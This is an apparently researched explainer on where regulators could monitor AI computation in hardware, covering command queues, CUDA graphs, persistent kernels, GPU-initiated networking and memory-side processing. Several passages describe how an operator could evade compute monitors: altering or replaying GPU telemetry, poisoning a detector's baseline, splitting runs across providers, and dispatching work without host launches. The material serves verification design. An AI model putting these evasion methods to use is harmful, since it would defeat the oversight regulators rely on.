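# Where to Monitor AI Computation in the Hardware Stack

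## The parts of an AI computer and what a monitoring point is

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the computing power needed to build and run it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, gives practical reasons why regulators like this approach. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and computing work can be counted. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

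Law already uses these counts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. Article 51(3) of the Act provides for updates to the threshold but contains no automatic formula, and Ansari's account of April 2026 still gives 10^25 FLOP as the figure in force. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The order took effect in October 2023, and the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). It also set a threshold based on the speed of a machine rather than the total work in a training run, under which cloud companies had reporting duties if their clusters exceeded 10^20 operations per second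 and 100 Gbit/s of networking.

All of these rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical way to check those figures in the EU, the US or the UK. On a plain reading, the FLOP thresholds also count operations regardless of where in the machine they happen, so a multiplication inside a memory chip would add as much as one inside a graphics processor. But a monitor has to be placed somewhere in the machine, and its location determines what it can detect.

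### One matrix multiplication, from program to result

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × N × K steps, each with one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 × M × N × K FLOP. When all three dimensions are 8,192, as in one of the guide's examples, the total is about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP. A training run would need roughly nine trillion multiplications of this size to reach the EU threshold.

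The product begins as a line in a program on the **host**, meaning the general-purpose processor (CPU) and the system software that load programs and normally send work to other processors. In the DGX B200, an AI server from the chip maker NVIDIA, the host has two 56-core CPUs and its own 2 TB of memory. The server also has eight graphics processors (GPUs), which do the heavy arithmetic. GPUs are the most common **accelerators**, or processors whose design suits AI arithmetic. Another is Google's TPU, which How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory.

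Between the program and the GPU comes the **driver**, the vendor's software that translates a program's requests into hardware commands. Sending such a command is host dispatch, and it is the normal way for work on an accelerator to start. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, trace the route on NVIDIA hardware:

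1. The driver writes the commands into a buffer in memory.
2. It adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a **command queue**, which has the form of a ring that the driver fills and the GPU empties.
3. It moves the pointer that marks the end of the queue, then writes to a "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work.
4. The GPU reads the entry, fetches the commands and passes them to the right engine, for example the one for computing or the one for copying data.
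5. When the commands have finished, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed memory address. By checking that address the host finds out that the result is ready.

One GPU can hold queues from several programs. *VUDA* (2026), a paper on running graphics and compute work side by side, explains that the driver groups the queues and lists the groups that are ready to run, and that the GPU fetches commands from a queue only when the schedule reaches its group. The host's request and the GPU's execution are therefore separate events, so a log of requests doesn't record what the GPU ran.

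An accelerator does its arithmetic in many identical compute units. The A100, an older NVIDIA GPU and the worked example in NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, has 108 of these units and a 40 MB cache that they share. It also has 80 GB of **high-bandwidth memory** (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor in the same package. The two input matrices are stored in the HBM. A **memory controller**, the circuit that turns requests for data into timed read and write commands, fetches them piece by piece. The GPU divides the output matrix into tiles and assigns each tile to a compute unit. If each tile is 256 by 128 numbers, our product has 2,048 tiles, and an A100 that processes one tile per unit at a time finishes them in 19 rounds.

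At the A100's peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the arithmetic takes about 3.5 milliseconds. Reading both inputs once and writing the output moves about 400 MB, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds at the memory's full speed. NVIDIA calls an operation like this math limited, because the arithmetic takes longer than the memory traffic. If one of the matrices is replaced with a single column of numbers, as happens when a layer of a model handles one input at a time, the GPU does only about one operation for each byte it fetches. The compute units are then mostly idle while data is fetched, and the operation is memory limited. Which part of the machine is busy therefore depends on the shape of the matrices as well as the amount of work.

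A matrix product too large for one GPU must be split across several, which then exchange partial results. In the DGX B200, this traffic crosses NVLink, NVIDIA's **link between accelerators**, through two switches with a combined bandwidth of 14.4 TB/s. Traffic to other servers leaves through **network cards**. The machine has eight for cluster traffic, each with a top speed of 400 Gbit/s.

The remaining parts do no AI arithmetic. The **management controller** is a small separate computer, with its own network port, that lets staff supervise the server remotely. The server's six **power supplies** deliver up to 3.3 kW each, and every operation described above draws current through them. If two are unplugged, the maximum power of each GPU falls from 1,000 to 800 watts. If fewer than three work, the server cannot boot, but the management controller stays available.

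### Capture, read path and judgement

A monitoring point is the place in the hardware where a device or program captures a signal about computation. Almost any part on the route above could be one. A verifier is the party that checks someone else's claims about computer use. Besides the monitoring point, it has to know the **read path**, the route by which the signal reaches the party that relies on it, and where the **judging** happens, meaning who runs the software that turns readings into a conclusion, and on which machine.

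A measurement can be made in one part of the computer and changed in another before a monitor receives it. NVIDIA GPUs, for example, measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Routine measurements that a device reports about itself are called telemetry, and programs can read these through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari read nine such values once a second and trained a classifier on them that separated AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The values originate on the accelerator but pass through software on the host, and if the party under suspicion runs the host, it can change them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that such software could report values that nobody measured, or replay a recording of permitted work while a hidden job runs. A better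 classifier would not solve this problem, because it would receive only the false values.

Gargiulo and Kulp's own experiment used a Rogowski probe, a coil around the GPU's power cable that picks up the current from its magnetic field. In their set-up, the verifier owns the probe and the other party keeps full control of the GPU. The coil and the chip's power reading respond to much the same physical activity, but the coil's signal doesn't pass through the host's software. This method requires physical access to the machine and probably a continuous presence on site, and the probe's output also needs protection against tampering.

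Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge the problem, and their result holds only if the hardware solves it. To protect the read path, the monitor must get the counter values from a source that the monitored party cannot alter, and the telemetry must carry a signature so that nobody can swap or replay it in transit. To protect the judging, they also want attestation, a signed statement by a device about its software, to show that nobody has replaced the classifier with one that labels everything as harmless.

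Judging can go wrong even when the capture and the read path are sound. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that compares a GPU's current with earlier recordings of permitted work and flags whatever looks too different. The alarm threshold is set so that only 5% of 340 five-second windows of permitted work exceed it. When Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training (90 seconds) into that set, without touching the probe, the threshold rose and the detector missed every window of one run that hid training beside ordinary use.

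Hardware proposals try to do other jobs besides monitoring. Ansari separates monitoring, which detects what someone uses compute for, from verification, which establishes that a claim of compliance is true, and from enforcement, which constrains or penalises a breach. Recording power use with a probe on a cable is monitoring, and comparing that record with what the owner declared is verification. A chip that stops working when its licence runs out enforces a rule, and could do so without any information about the work it was doing. People often confuse these jobs and credit a mechanism with one it doesn't do. For example, existing electricity meters in data centres can reveal a large load, but Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way.

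### How much, what kind, and which workload

The legal thresholds depend on how much compute a training run used, which must be counted or estimated across every chip for the whole run. Even at peak speed, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so runs of that size use thousands of chips, and a monitor on one chip measures only a small fraction of the total. The count also depends on where it is taken. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a matrix extends slightly past the edge of a tile. The calculation needs only 0.39% more operations than if the matrix fit the tiles exactly, but the GPU executes 1.5 times as many because it processes the nearly empty tiles in full. A formula in the program and a counter in the arithmetic units would therefore give different totals for the same matrix multiplication.

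A monitor may also need to identify what class of work ran: training, inference (the use of a finished model) or something that isn't AI at all. Some proposed agreements would restrict large training runs and leave inference alone. A single matrix multiplication isn't enough to tell the two apart, since the same product may occur in either, but the sequence of operations differs. Inference consists of forward passes through the model. A training step adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, and then an optimiser update that changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update was the clearest sign of training in the electrical current. A monitor can recognise the training pattern without counting operations, so its result doesn't include a FLOP total.

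The hardest question for a monitor to answer is exactly which workload ran. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for this kind of monitoring, Shavit (2023) wanted inspectors to be able to establish a run's total compute, properties of its training data, its settings and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. They would do this partly from snapshots of the weights saved by the chip's built-in software. Kimpson's monitor has an easier task. The owner declares the permitted work, and the monitor has to show only whether the GPU ran anything else. It doesn't have to identify the extra job, so an inspector who receives an alarm may not learn from it what ran.

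### Tenants and owners

Whether a read path is good enough depends on who runs the computation and who receives the readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two situations. In one, a **cloud tenant** rents GPU time and the cloud provider monitors it. The tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system, the hardware or the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers), so it cannot alter the route by which NVML readings reach the provider. A dishonest tenant's remaining options are to disguise the work itself or to split a training run across several providers so that each provider handles only a piece below the reporting threshold.

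In the other situation, a company or a state **owns and runs the hardware**, and the verifier is an outsider, such as a regulator or another government. Below, *operator* always means this owner, whose use of the hardware is in question. The operator controls the whole software stack and decides what runs when. The NVML readings that served the cloud provider well now pass through the operator's software, so without hardware protection they are about as trustworthy as the operator's own statements. Shavit assumes an operator that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and allows for one with the skills of a government hacking group. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, distrust the device as well as the host, because a resourceful operator might modify a GPU or present a virtual one in its place. They look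 for timing and memory measurements that track real computing activity even under those conditions.

Both situations will often occur together. A provider that watches its tenants may also train its own models, and for that work it is an operator like any other. Executive Order 14110 relied on cloud companies to identify and report large training runs on their machines. Ansari considers this a useful administrative precedent, but adds that nobody has tested whether such reports are accurate and complete when someone is trying to evade them.

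## Host dispatch: which component starts an operation

Host dispatch is the host's act of sending a command that starts an operation on another device. On a GPU the operation is usually a **kernel**, which NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* defines as a function that many threads execute in parallel. Programmers call the start of a kernel a launch. Loading a program, reserving memory and creating a command queue are not dispatch, because they prepare operations without starting any. The host also dispatches nothing when it writes a user's question into memory for a program already running on the GPU to pick up, because it is only supplying data.

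### The path of a single command

On an NVIDIA GPU, the driver fills the command buffer and rings the doorbell from inside the program's process, without calling the operating system. The operating system's only role is to map the doorbell register into the program's address space beforehand. In the machine that Yan and colleagues tested, the queue was in GPU memory and the command buffer was in host memory, so the GPU's front end had to fetch the commands from the host. Once the GPU kernel is running, the host has nothing more to do. The GPU can add a timestamp with nanosecond resolution to the value that signals completion.

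AMD's method is similar. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues*, the operating system's driver checks and creates a queue once, then adds it to the list that the GPU's scheduling firmware works through. The application then writes commands into the queue and rings the doorbell itself. Microsoft's *user mode work submission* describes doorbells as a feature of most current or upcoming GPUs with hardware scheduling. The operating system may therefore handle only the creation of the queue, even when the host starts every operation.

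One doorbell write can also start many operations. To time the GPU's copy hardware, Yan and colleagues put all their warm-up transfers, test transfers and completion markers into a single buffer and submitted it once. The driver did nothing more until the GPU had finished the sequence.

### From one command per kernel to one command per run

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the model. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 293 kernel launches per token for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, when each operation has its own kernel. Each launch took 3.8 microseconds on a B200 GPU, for a total of 1.1 milliseconds per token.

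The relative overhead of a launch depends on how long the kernel runs. A launch that takes a few microseconds adds about 0.1% to the 3.5-millisecond matrix multiplication in the earlier A100 example. If the second matrix is just a single column, the multiplication takes only about 70 microseconds, and the same launch adds more than 5%.

The usual remedy is a **graph**. The program records a sequence of kernels and their dependencies, uploads the recording to the GPU and later starts the whole sequence with one command. Yan and colleagues compared NVIDIA's CUDA 11.8 and CUDA 13.0 on chains of up to 2,000 kernels. In CUDA 11.8, the driver rang the doorbell more often as the chain grew, and launching 2,000 kernels took the CPU 209 microseconds. In CUDA 13.0, the driver rang it once regardless of the chain's length, and the launch time rose only from 1.9 to 5.9 microseconds. The commands grew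 from 340 to 2,216 bytes, less than one byte for each added kernel. That is too little to describe each kernel, so the descriptions must already be in the recording.

With graphs, the host usually still has to make one launch per token. A server normally processes several users' requests together as a batch, which changes as requests arrive and finish. Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blink* that standard serving software returns to the CPU after every token to update the batch, manage memory and launch the next graph. To test how much the GPU depends on this CPU work, they ran a file-compression program on the same CPUs. Output fell from 7,475 to 1,961 tokens per second. The kernels took as long as before, but the gaps between them grew from about 1 to 40 microseconds.

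A program on the GPU can make these decisions instead. NVIDIA's dynamic parallelism feature lets one kernel launch another, and NVIDIA's software can also launch whole graphs from the device. HiHAT's *CUDA Graphs Update 2023* (2023) describes a "fire-and-forget" launch, which runs the new graph alongside the one that started it, and a "tail" launch, which runs it afterwards. NVIDIA presents device-side launch as a way to avoid interrupting the GPU when the next step depends on data available only at runtime.

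Blink uses both fire-and-forget and tail launches. A small scheduler kernel with 256 threads runs indefinitely on the GPU. It scans 4,096 slots in GPU memory for new requests, which takes 1 to 5 microseconds, then picks the recorded graph that best fits the batch and launches it. When the graph has written its token, the scheduler picks the next graph. A fire-and-forget launch takes about 2 microseconds, compared with 11 to 17 when the host launches the same graph. CUDA allows only 120 fire-and-forget launches from one run of the parent graph, so at that limit the scheduler uses a tail launch to replace itself with a new copy. Its records stay in GPU memory, and the new copy continues from the same point without the host.

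A **persistent kernel**, or mega-kernel, removes even these launches. Cheng and colleagues' MPK compiles the whole model into a single kernel that stays on the GPU until the workload is finished. On a B200, 144 of the 148 compute units act as workers and the other four run schedulers. The compiler splits the 293 operations of Qwen3-8B into 13,867 small tasks. Each worker takes a task from its queues in GPU memory, runs it and updates a counter when it finishes. A task that depends on others can run once the counter shows that they are all done.

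Tasks of predictable length are already in the queues when execution begins. The schedulers hand out tasks of unpredictable length as they become ready. Attention is one example, because its running time depends on the length of each user's text. Even admitting new requests and removing finished ones is a task inside the kernel. The in-kernel scheduler takes up 0.28% of total running time.

To see how far the number of launches can fall, suppose a model with 80 layers and 10 kernels per layer produces 1,000 tokens on one GPU. This example leaves out the initial pass that reads the user's question.

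| Arrangement | What starts the work | Host launches |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel by kernel | One host command for each of 80 × 10 × 1,000 kernels | 800,000 |
| One graph per token | One host command for every 800 recorded kernels | 1,000 |
| Graphs launched on the device | A scheduler kernel, which launches about 1,000 graphs itself | About 1 |
| Persistent kernel | Workers that take tasks from queues in GPU memory | About 1 |

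The model's arithmetic is essentially the same in all four rows, so the FLOP total hardly changes while the number of host launches falls by a factor of 800,000. With the overheads Cheng and colleagues measured on the B200, launching would take about 3 seconds in the first arrangement and 0.64 seconds in the second, because each kernel in a graph still adds 0.8 microseconds. Even within a single arrangement, the number of launches is a poor guide to the amount of work. If the GPU served 16 users in one batch, it would produce 16,000 tokens with the same number of launches.

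### How much speed developers gain

Cheng and colleagues compared MPK with SGLang and vLLM, two heavily optimised serving systems that launch separate kernels. With one request at a time, MPK was 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast as the faster of the two, with the largest gains on small models and new GPUs. For Qwen3-8B on an A100, MPK reduced the time per token from 14.5 to 12.5 milliseconds. The lower limit is about 10 milliseconds, because the GPU has to read 16 GB of model weights for every token.

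Only part of the gain comes from avoiding launches. With graphs, launch overhead on the B200 was already down to about 0.2 milliseconds per token. Persistent kernels also save time because a worker can load data for its next task while it computes the current one, whereas separate kernels have to wait for each other. This overlap alone sped up the model's final layer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. Developers would therefore have a reason to use persistent kernels even if launches took no time.

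Blink's results isolate the effect of the host better because one of the systems it was compared with, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, ran the same compiled model code. Blink's maximum throughput was 6% to 37% higher than TensorRT-LLM's. The 37% gain was for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so each GPU step is short and the CPU takes up a large share of the time. With a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token, the gain was 8%, and the two systems took almost the same time per token at moderate load.

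Blink's advantage was much larger when other programs kept the CPU busy. Its throughput hardly changed, while the three competing systems kept only 28% to 64% of theirs. A data centre that stopped relying on the host CPU to start operations could sell the CPU time to other customers, so it has a financial reason to make the change as well as a technical one.

*Ada-MK* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a commercial deployment of a persistent kernel in an online advertising system, where kernel launches could take up 14.6% of inference time. The persistent kernel raised throughput for single requests by up to 23.6% over TensorRT-LLM on an NVIDIA L20. It handles only token-by-token generation, and TensorRT-LLM still processes the incoming text.

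Some published gains have other causes. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 1.33 times over a graph of standard kernels on an NVIDIA L4. But its persistent kernel used 8-bit weights while the standard kernels used 16-bit weights, so it read about half as much weight data. In a task limited by memory traffic, that difference could account for the whole gain.

The technique also does not suit all hardware. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) argues that Apple's GPUs are a poor match, because Apple's public programming interface cannot make all parts of a running kernel wait for each other and Apple's MLX software already hides most launch overhead. The experiment covered one block of one model on one chip, and the paper calls it exploratory.

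All these measurements are of inference. Training typically processes many tokens at once in large matrix products, for which the launch overhead is closer to the 0.1% in the example above. Developers of training software therefore have less speed to gain by giving up host launches, although they might still want the overlap between tasks.

### Transfers that the accelerator starts

A model spread over several servers also needs network transfers, and the host used to start these too. Large clusters use **RDMA** (remote direct memory access), in which a network card reads from and writes to memory directly, without involving the operating system in each transfer. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) describes how control moved to the GPU. At first, CPU threads managed both the data and the commands. Later, network cards could read GPU memory directly, but the CPU still issued the commands.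 In the newest arrangement, GPU threads issue them.

The mechanism closely resembles host dispatch, with the GPU in the host's role. GPU threads write a description of the transfer, including its type, addresses and size, into a queue in GPU memory. They then write to the network card's doorbell over PCIe, the link that connects the cards inside a server. The card reads the description, moves the data and posts a completion notice. A single kernel may start hundreds of transfers this way.

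Letting GPU kernels start transfers is particularly useful for mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, which may be on other servers, and the choice depends on the token. According to *NCCL EP* (2026), control on the device lets a kernel act on these choices as it computes, without handing each transfer to a CPU thread. Kernels have been able to start transfers through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, since version 2.28.

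A program's use of GPU-initiated networking doesn't show whether the host took part, because the same kernel code can run on either of two versions of the layer underneath. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) describes both. In one, the GPU sends its request directly to the network card, without host dispatch. In the other, the GPU places its request in a queue, and a CPU thread passes it to the card.

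Storage drives that follow the common NVMe standard also take commands from queues in memory and have doorbells, so a GPU can in principle request data from them itself. In OS2G, a system described by Siavashi and colleagues, a network card with its own processor instead runs the storage software and delivers training data straight to the GPU, bypassing the host.

### Computation in switches and network cards

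Some operations run on neither the host nor the accelerator. The main examples run in the network, apart from those that run in memory devices that compute, which receive commands in their own way.

When several GPUs train copies of a model on different data, they must add up their gradients, the corrections that each has calculated for the weights. The GPUs can exchange the gradients and add them on their own compute units, or a switch that supports **in-network reduction** can collect them, add them and return the total. NVIDIA calls in-network reduction on its links between GPUs NVLink SHARP, and a running kernel can trigger it with a memory instruction. The host configures the switch beforehand but doesn't need to send a command for each sum.

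The switch would do roughly one operation for every million on the GPUs. Adding the gradients of eight GPUs takes seven additions per weight. The forward and backward passes together take about six FLOP per weight for every token, so a training step on a million tokens takes about six million FLOP per weight.

Network cards with their own processors can run ordinary programs. Blink used an NVIDIA BlueField-3, a card with 16 Arm cores and 32 GB of memory. The card received users' requests, converted the text into tokens, wrote the tokens into the GPU's memory and collected the answers. For inputs of 10 to 2,048 tokens, its tokenizer was 8 to 19.7 times as fast as a widely used one on an Intel server processor. Siavashi and colleagues left the scheduling of each step to the GPU because the card has too few cores to do it quickly enough.

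A system can use such a card and still rely on host dispatch. In Conspirator, another system they describe, the card's processor schedules machine-learning jobs, but the host CPU still launches the kernels and retrieves the results.

### What remains when the host stops dispatching

Siavashi and colleagues call Blink "CPU-free", meaning that the CPU takes no part in serving requests once the system has started. Their test server still has a host, which it needs for set-up, and the server's work leaves observable traces.

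The server had an H100 GPU, two Intel processors and 256 GB of ordinary memory. In some tests, 90 processor cores did work unrelated to the model, compressing a large file or building a compiler, while the GPU answered requests.

The host had also prepared everything that the GPU ran. At start-up it loaded the model and recorded graphs for many combinations of batch size and text length, 650 to 1,000 of them for the models tested. The scheduler could then launch any of these graphs any number of times. Transfers that the GPU starts also require preparation by the host. Before a GPU can ring a network card's doorbell, host software has to reserve the doorbell, register the GPU memory that will hold the queue, and create the queue. Baydamirli and Unat recorded these calls to find out which GPU owned each queue and where its transfers went.

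A log of host launches would contain almost no entries after start-up. But a meter on the server's power supply recorded 1.1 to 1.4 kilowatts, about the same as for the three systems in which the CPU scheduled every step. Requests and answers also crossed a network link between the server and the BlueField card, which was in a separate machine.

Baydamirli and Unat found a trace inside the server as well. When the host prepared a doorbell for the GPU, their tool substituted a page of ordinary host memory. The GPU's writes landed there, and a CPU thread recorded each one and passed it on to the real network card. The tool revealed individual transfers that existing profilers had missed, but it works only if whoever controls the host lets it run. It also depends on the GPU writing to another device, so it records nothing when a worker in a persistent kernel takes its next task from a queue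 in GPU memory.

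## Memory that computes

**Memory-side processing** is computation done in or next to the memory chips instead of in the CPU or accelerator. Designers pursue it because many AI workloads now spend more time waiting for data than for arithmetic. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, an engineer from the memory maker Micron said that AI accelerators' computing speed roughly triples every two years, while HBM's transfer speed less than doubles, according to the Korean newspaper report *삼성 ‘연산’ SK ‘패키징’… ‘메모리 장벽’ 넘는다* (민, 2026).

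A memory chip can read data internally faster than it can send it out. DRAM, the standard type of main memory, consists of banks, which are grids of cells that hold one bit each. To read from a bank, the memory controller opens a row, which copies the whole row into a buffer, and then selects a small piece of it. The banks share the wires that leave the chip, so most of them wait while one sends its data. If the data stayed on the chip, all the banks could deliver it at once. Samsung's HBM-PIM, a version of HBM with arithmetic units inside, can process about 4.92 TB/s internally but send out only 1.23 TB/s, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

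Designs differ in how close to the memory cells they do arithmetic. Some put processors beside the memory, for example in the controller chip of a memory device. Others build processing units into the memory chip, next to the banks. A few add no processor and use the electrical behaviour of the cells to calculate. *NDS* (Singh, Nandi and colleagues, 2026) calls these three families processing near memory, in memory and using memory, respectively, while *An Experimental Evaluation of Machine Learning Training on a Real Processing-in-Memory System* (Gómez-Luna, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses "near memory" for both of the families that have processors.

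### Which operations suit memory

Whether an operation gains from moving into memory depends mainly on its **arithmetic intensity**, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it reads or writes. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP. The two inputs and the output have n² numbers each, which at 2 bytes per number is 6n² bytes in total, so the intensity is n/3. For the 8,192-wide matrices in the earlier A100 example, that is about 2,700 FLOP per byte. In the matrix-vector product from the same example, the second matrix is a single column. That product takes 2n² FLOP on about 2n² bytes, so its intensity is about 1.

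The A100 can do 312 trillion FLOP/s and read about 2 TB/s, so it must do about 156 FLOP per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy. SK hynix's AiM, a graphics memory chip with multipliers next to its banks, does 1 trillion FLOP/s on 1 TB/s of internal bandwidth. That is 1 FLOP per byte, almost exactly the ratio a matrix-vector product requires. Two AiM chips would match the A100's memory bandwidth, but matching its arithmetic rate would take 312. One AiM chip would need at least 1.1 seconds for the full matrix product, compared with 3.5 milliseconds on the A100, but would take only about twice as long as the A100 for the matrix-vector product.

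A model layer that handles b tokens at once falls between these two cases. It performs 2n²b FLOP on 2n² + 4nb bytes. With n at 8,192, its intensity is about 1 for one token, 16 for a batch of 16, and 4,100 for a training step on a million tokens. These figures assume that each number crosses the memory interface only once, which requires a large cache near the arithmetic units. Memory-side units have few registers and little or no cache, so they would have to read the same numbers repeatedly on large matrix products.

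Training is therefore a poor fit for memory that computes, and so is prefill, the first stage of inference, in which the model reads all of the user's text at once. Decoding, the token-by-token stage that follows, is a good fit as long as few users share a batch. The A100 reaches its balance point at a batch size of about 160, and larger batches gain little from faster access to the weights.

Batching doesn't help attention much. For each user, the model keeps intermediate results from the earlier text in a **KV cache**, which it must read for every new token. Each additional user adds another cache, so the arithmetic and the bytes read grow together and arithmetic intensity stays low. *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배* (권, 2026) reports SK hynix's calculation that the caches for 1,000 AI agents with contexts of 32,000 tokens each would need about 10.5 TB. That is about half the HBM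 in one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU Vera Rubin systems.

Training also has one low-intensity part, the optimiser update. For each weight, a common optimiser such as Adam reads the weight, its gradient and two running averages, does about a dozen operations and writes three numbers back. With 4-byte numbers, that is less than 1 FLOP per byte. By this measure, the optimiser update would be much better suited to computing in memory than the rest of the training step.

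### Units next to the banks

In HBM-PIM, half of the eight memory layers in a stack contain processing units. Each unit serves a pair of banks and reads from one at a time, at 250 to 300 MHz, according to *AME-PIM* (2026). It works on sixteen 16-bit numbers at once, the amount a bank delivers in one read, and can do little more than multiply and add. A model's weights stay in the banks, and the smaller input vector goes into registers beside the banks.

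The system controls these units through ordinary memory commands. *PIM-SHERPA* (2026) sets out the steps for a matrix-vector product:

1. The host writes the input numbers into the units' registers with normal DRAM writes.
2. It issues DRAM reads on the addresses of the weights. Each read makes the units multiply the weights by the inputs and add the products to a running total.
3. After the last weight, it issues a few more reads that do nothing except push the remaining values through the units.
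4. The totals move from the output registers into the DRAM, where the host can read them.

The units cannot run ahead of these commands. *Inclusive-PIM* (2023) notes that they save chip space by omitting the circuits that a normal processor uses to fetch its own instructions. Each step takes a fixed time, so the host needs no signal to know when an operation has ended. The method fails if a read never reaches the memory. If the CPU has the weights in its cache, it reads them from there and the multiplication doesn't happen. Software therefore has to keep the weights in a region of memory that the CPU doesn't cache.

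Processing the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix takes many commands. The matrix has 67 million weights, and each unit handles sixteen per step, so the units need 4.2 million steps in total. One command can drive many units at once, but even if each command drove eight, the matrix would take more than 500,000 commands.

AiM has much the same design in a different type of memory. Each bank has its own multipliers, a tree of adders and a lookup table for the activation functions of neural networks. Newer designs are also command-driven. *RH+* (2026) describes a command for HBM3 memory that triggers a multiplication in all banks at once. Together the banks draw so much current that the specification requires six to seven clock cycles between commands, or four if the system has enough power and cooling. In *Pimba* (2025), a proposed design for newer types of language model, the host sends the operands, a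 compute command for each operation across the banks, and a command to read the result.

In the computer-architecture papers, "host" means the processor the memory is attached to, which for HBM is normally the GPU. In that case, the 500,000 commands would come from a GPU kernel that the CPU had launched with a single command. If the kernel were persistent, as in the arrangements described earlier, the CPU might send no further commands for the rest of the run.

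### UPMEM and the training study

UPMEM was the first company to sell a general-purpose design in this family. Its chips fit on standard memory modules, 16 to a module, and each chip has eight small processors and eight memory banks. Each processor has its own 64 MB of DRAM, 24 KB of instruction memory and a 64 KB scratchpad. It adds 32-bit integers and multiplies 8-bit integers in hardware, but emulates floating-point arithmetic in software.

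The host copies data into the banks, starts the program and copies the results out at the end. In between, the processors fetch and run their own instructions, so the host does not send a command for each operation. The processors can exchange data with one another only through the host. In a neural network spread over many banks, each processor would compute a slice of a layer's output. The next layer would need all the slices, so the host would have to collect and redistribute them after almost every layer.

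Gómez-Luna and colleagues, some of whom worked at UPMEM, tested this hardware on machine-learning training. Their system had about 20 memory modules, with a total of 2,524 processors running at 425 MHz and 158 GB of memory. They tested four classical methods: linear regression, logistic regression, decision trees and K-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups. All four are limited by memory access on a CPU because they do little arithmetic on each number they read. The training data stayed in the memory modules between iterations, and only intermediate results went through the host.

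The team adapted the programs to the hardware by replacing floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, reducing precision where accuracy allowed it, and using a lookup table for the sigmoid function in logistic regression. Decision-tree training ran 27 to 113 times as fast as on an 8-core Intel Xeon and 1.34 to 4.5 times as fast as on an A100. K-means was 2.8 times as fast as on the CPU and 3.2 times as fast as on the GPU. The comparison with the A100 is more informative, because the CPU is small relative to 20 modules of processors. The gains also come from workloads that suit the hardware, since a decision tree consists mostly of comparisons, which the UPMEM processors can do directly.

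Gómez-Luna and colleagues left neural networks out of their study. Training them reuses data heavily and takes a lot of floating-point arithmetic, and the researchers considered GPUs and TPUs well established for it. *PIM-AI* (2024) describes UPMEM's processors as unsuitable for language-model inference too, because of their limited operations and low speed. The study by Gómez-Luna and colleagues is evidence that some models can be trained in memory, but not the neural networks that compute governance is concerned with.

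### Processors beside the memory

A processor outside the memory chips can be larger, because it doesn't take space from the cells. It can sit in a memory expander, a device that adds memory to a server through CXL (Compute Express Link). CXL is a standard connection that lets a CPU use a device's memory as if it were its own. In *Low-overhead General-purpose Near-Data Processing in CXL Memory Expanders*, Ham, Hong and colleagues (2024) designed an expander with built-in processors, called M²NDP, and tested it only in simulation. It has 256 GB of memory and 32 processing units that run RISC-V programs, with vector instructions that work on several numbers at once. The simulated configuration implies a peak speed of about 4 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s. The units can read the memory at 409.6 GB/s, while the CXL link to the host carries 64 GB/s in each direction.

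During set-up, the host's driver reserves a range of memory addresses and enters it in a filter at the device's input. To start a program, the host writes the program's number and its arguments to one of those addresses with an ordinary store instruction. The filter recognises the address and passes the write to the device's controller instead of the memory. The write takes about 75 nanoseconds one way, while an ordinary GPU launch takes a few microseconds.

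The device's controller then creates a small thread for each piece of data, typically 32 bytes, and when one thread finishes, another takes its place. For the 8,192-wide matrix, one write by the host would lead to about 4.2 million threads. A program can also run in several phases, each with a new set of threads, and the device can run up to 48 programs at once. To find out whether a program has finished, the host reads a status value or makes a read that the device answers only when the program ends. The threads don't normally use the CXL link while they run, although the device may have to get a memory address translation from the host if it hasn't stored one.

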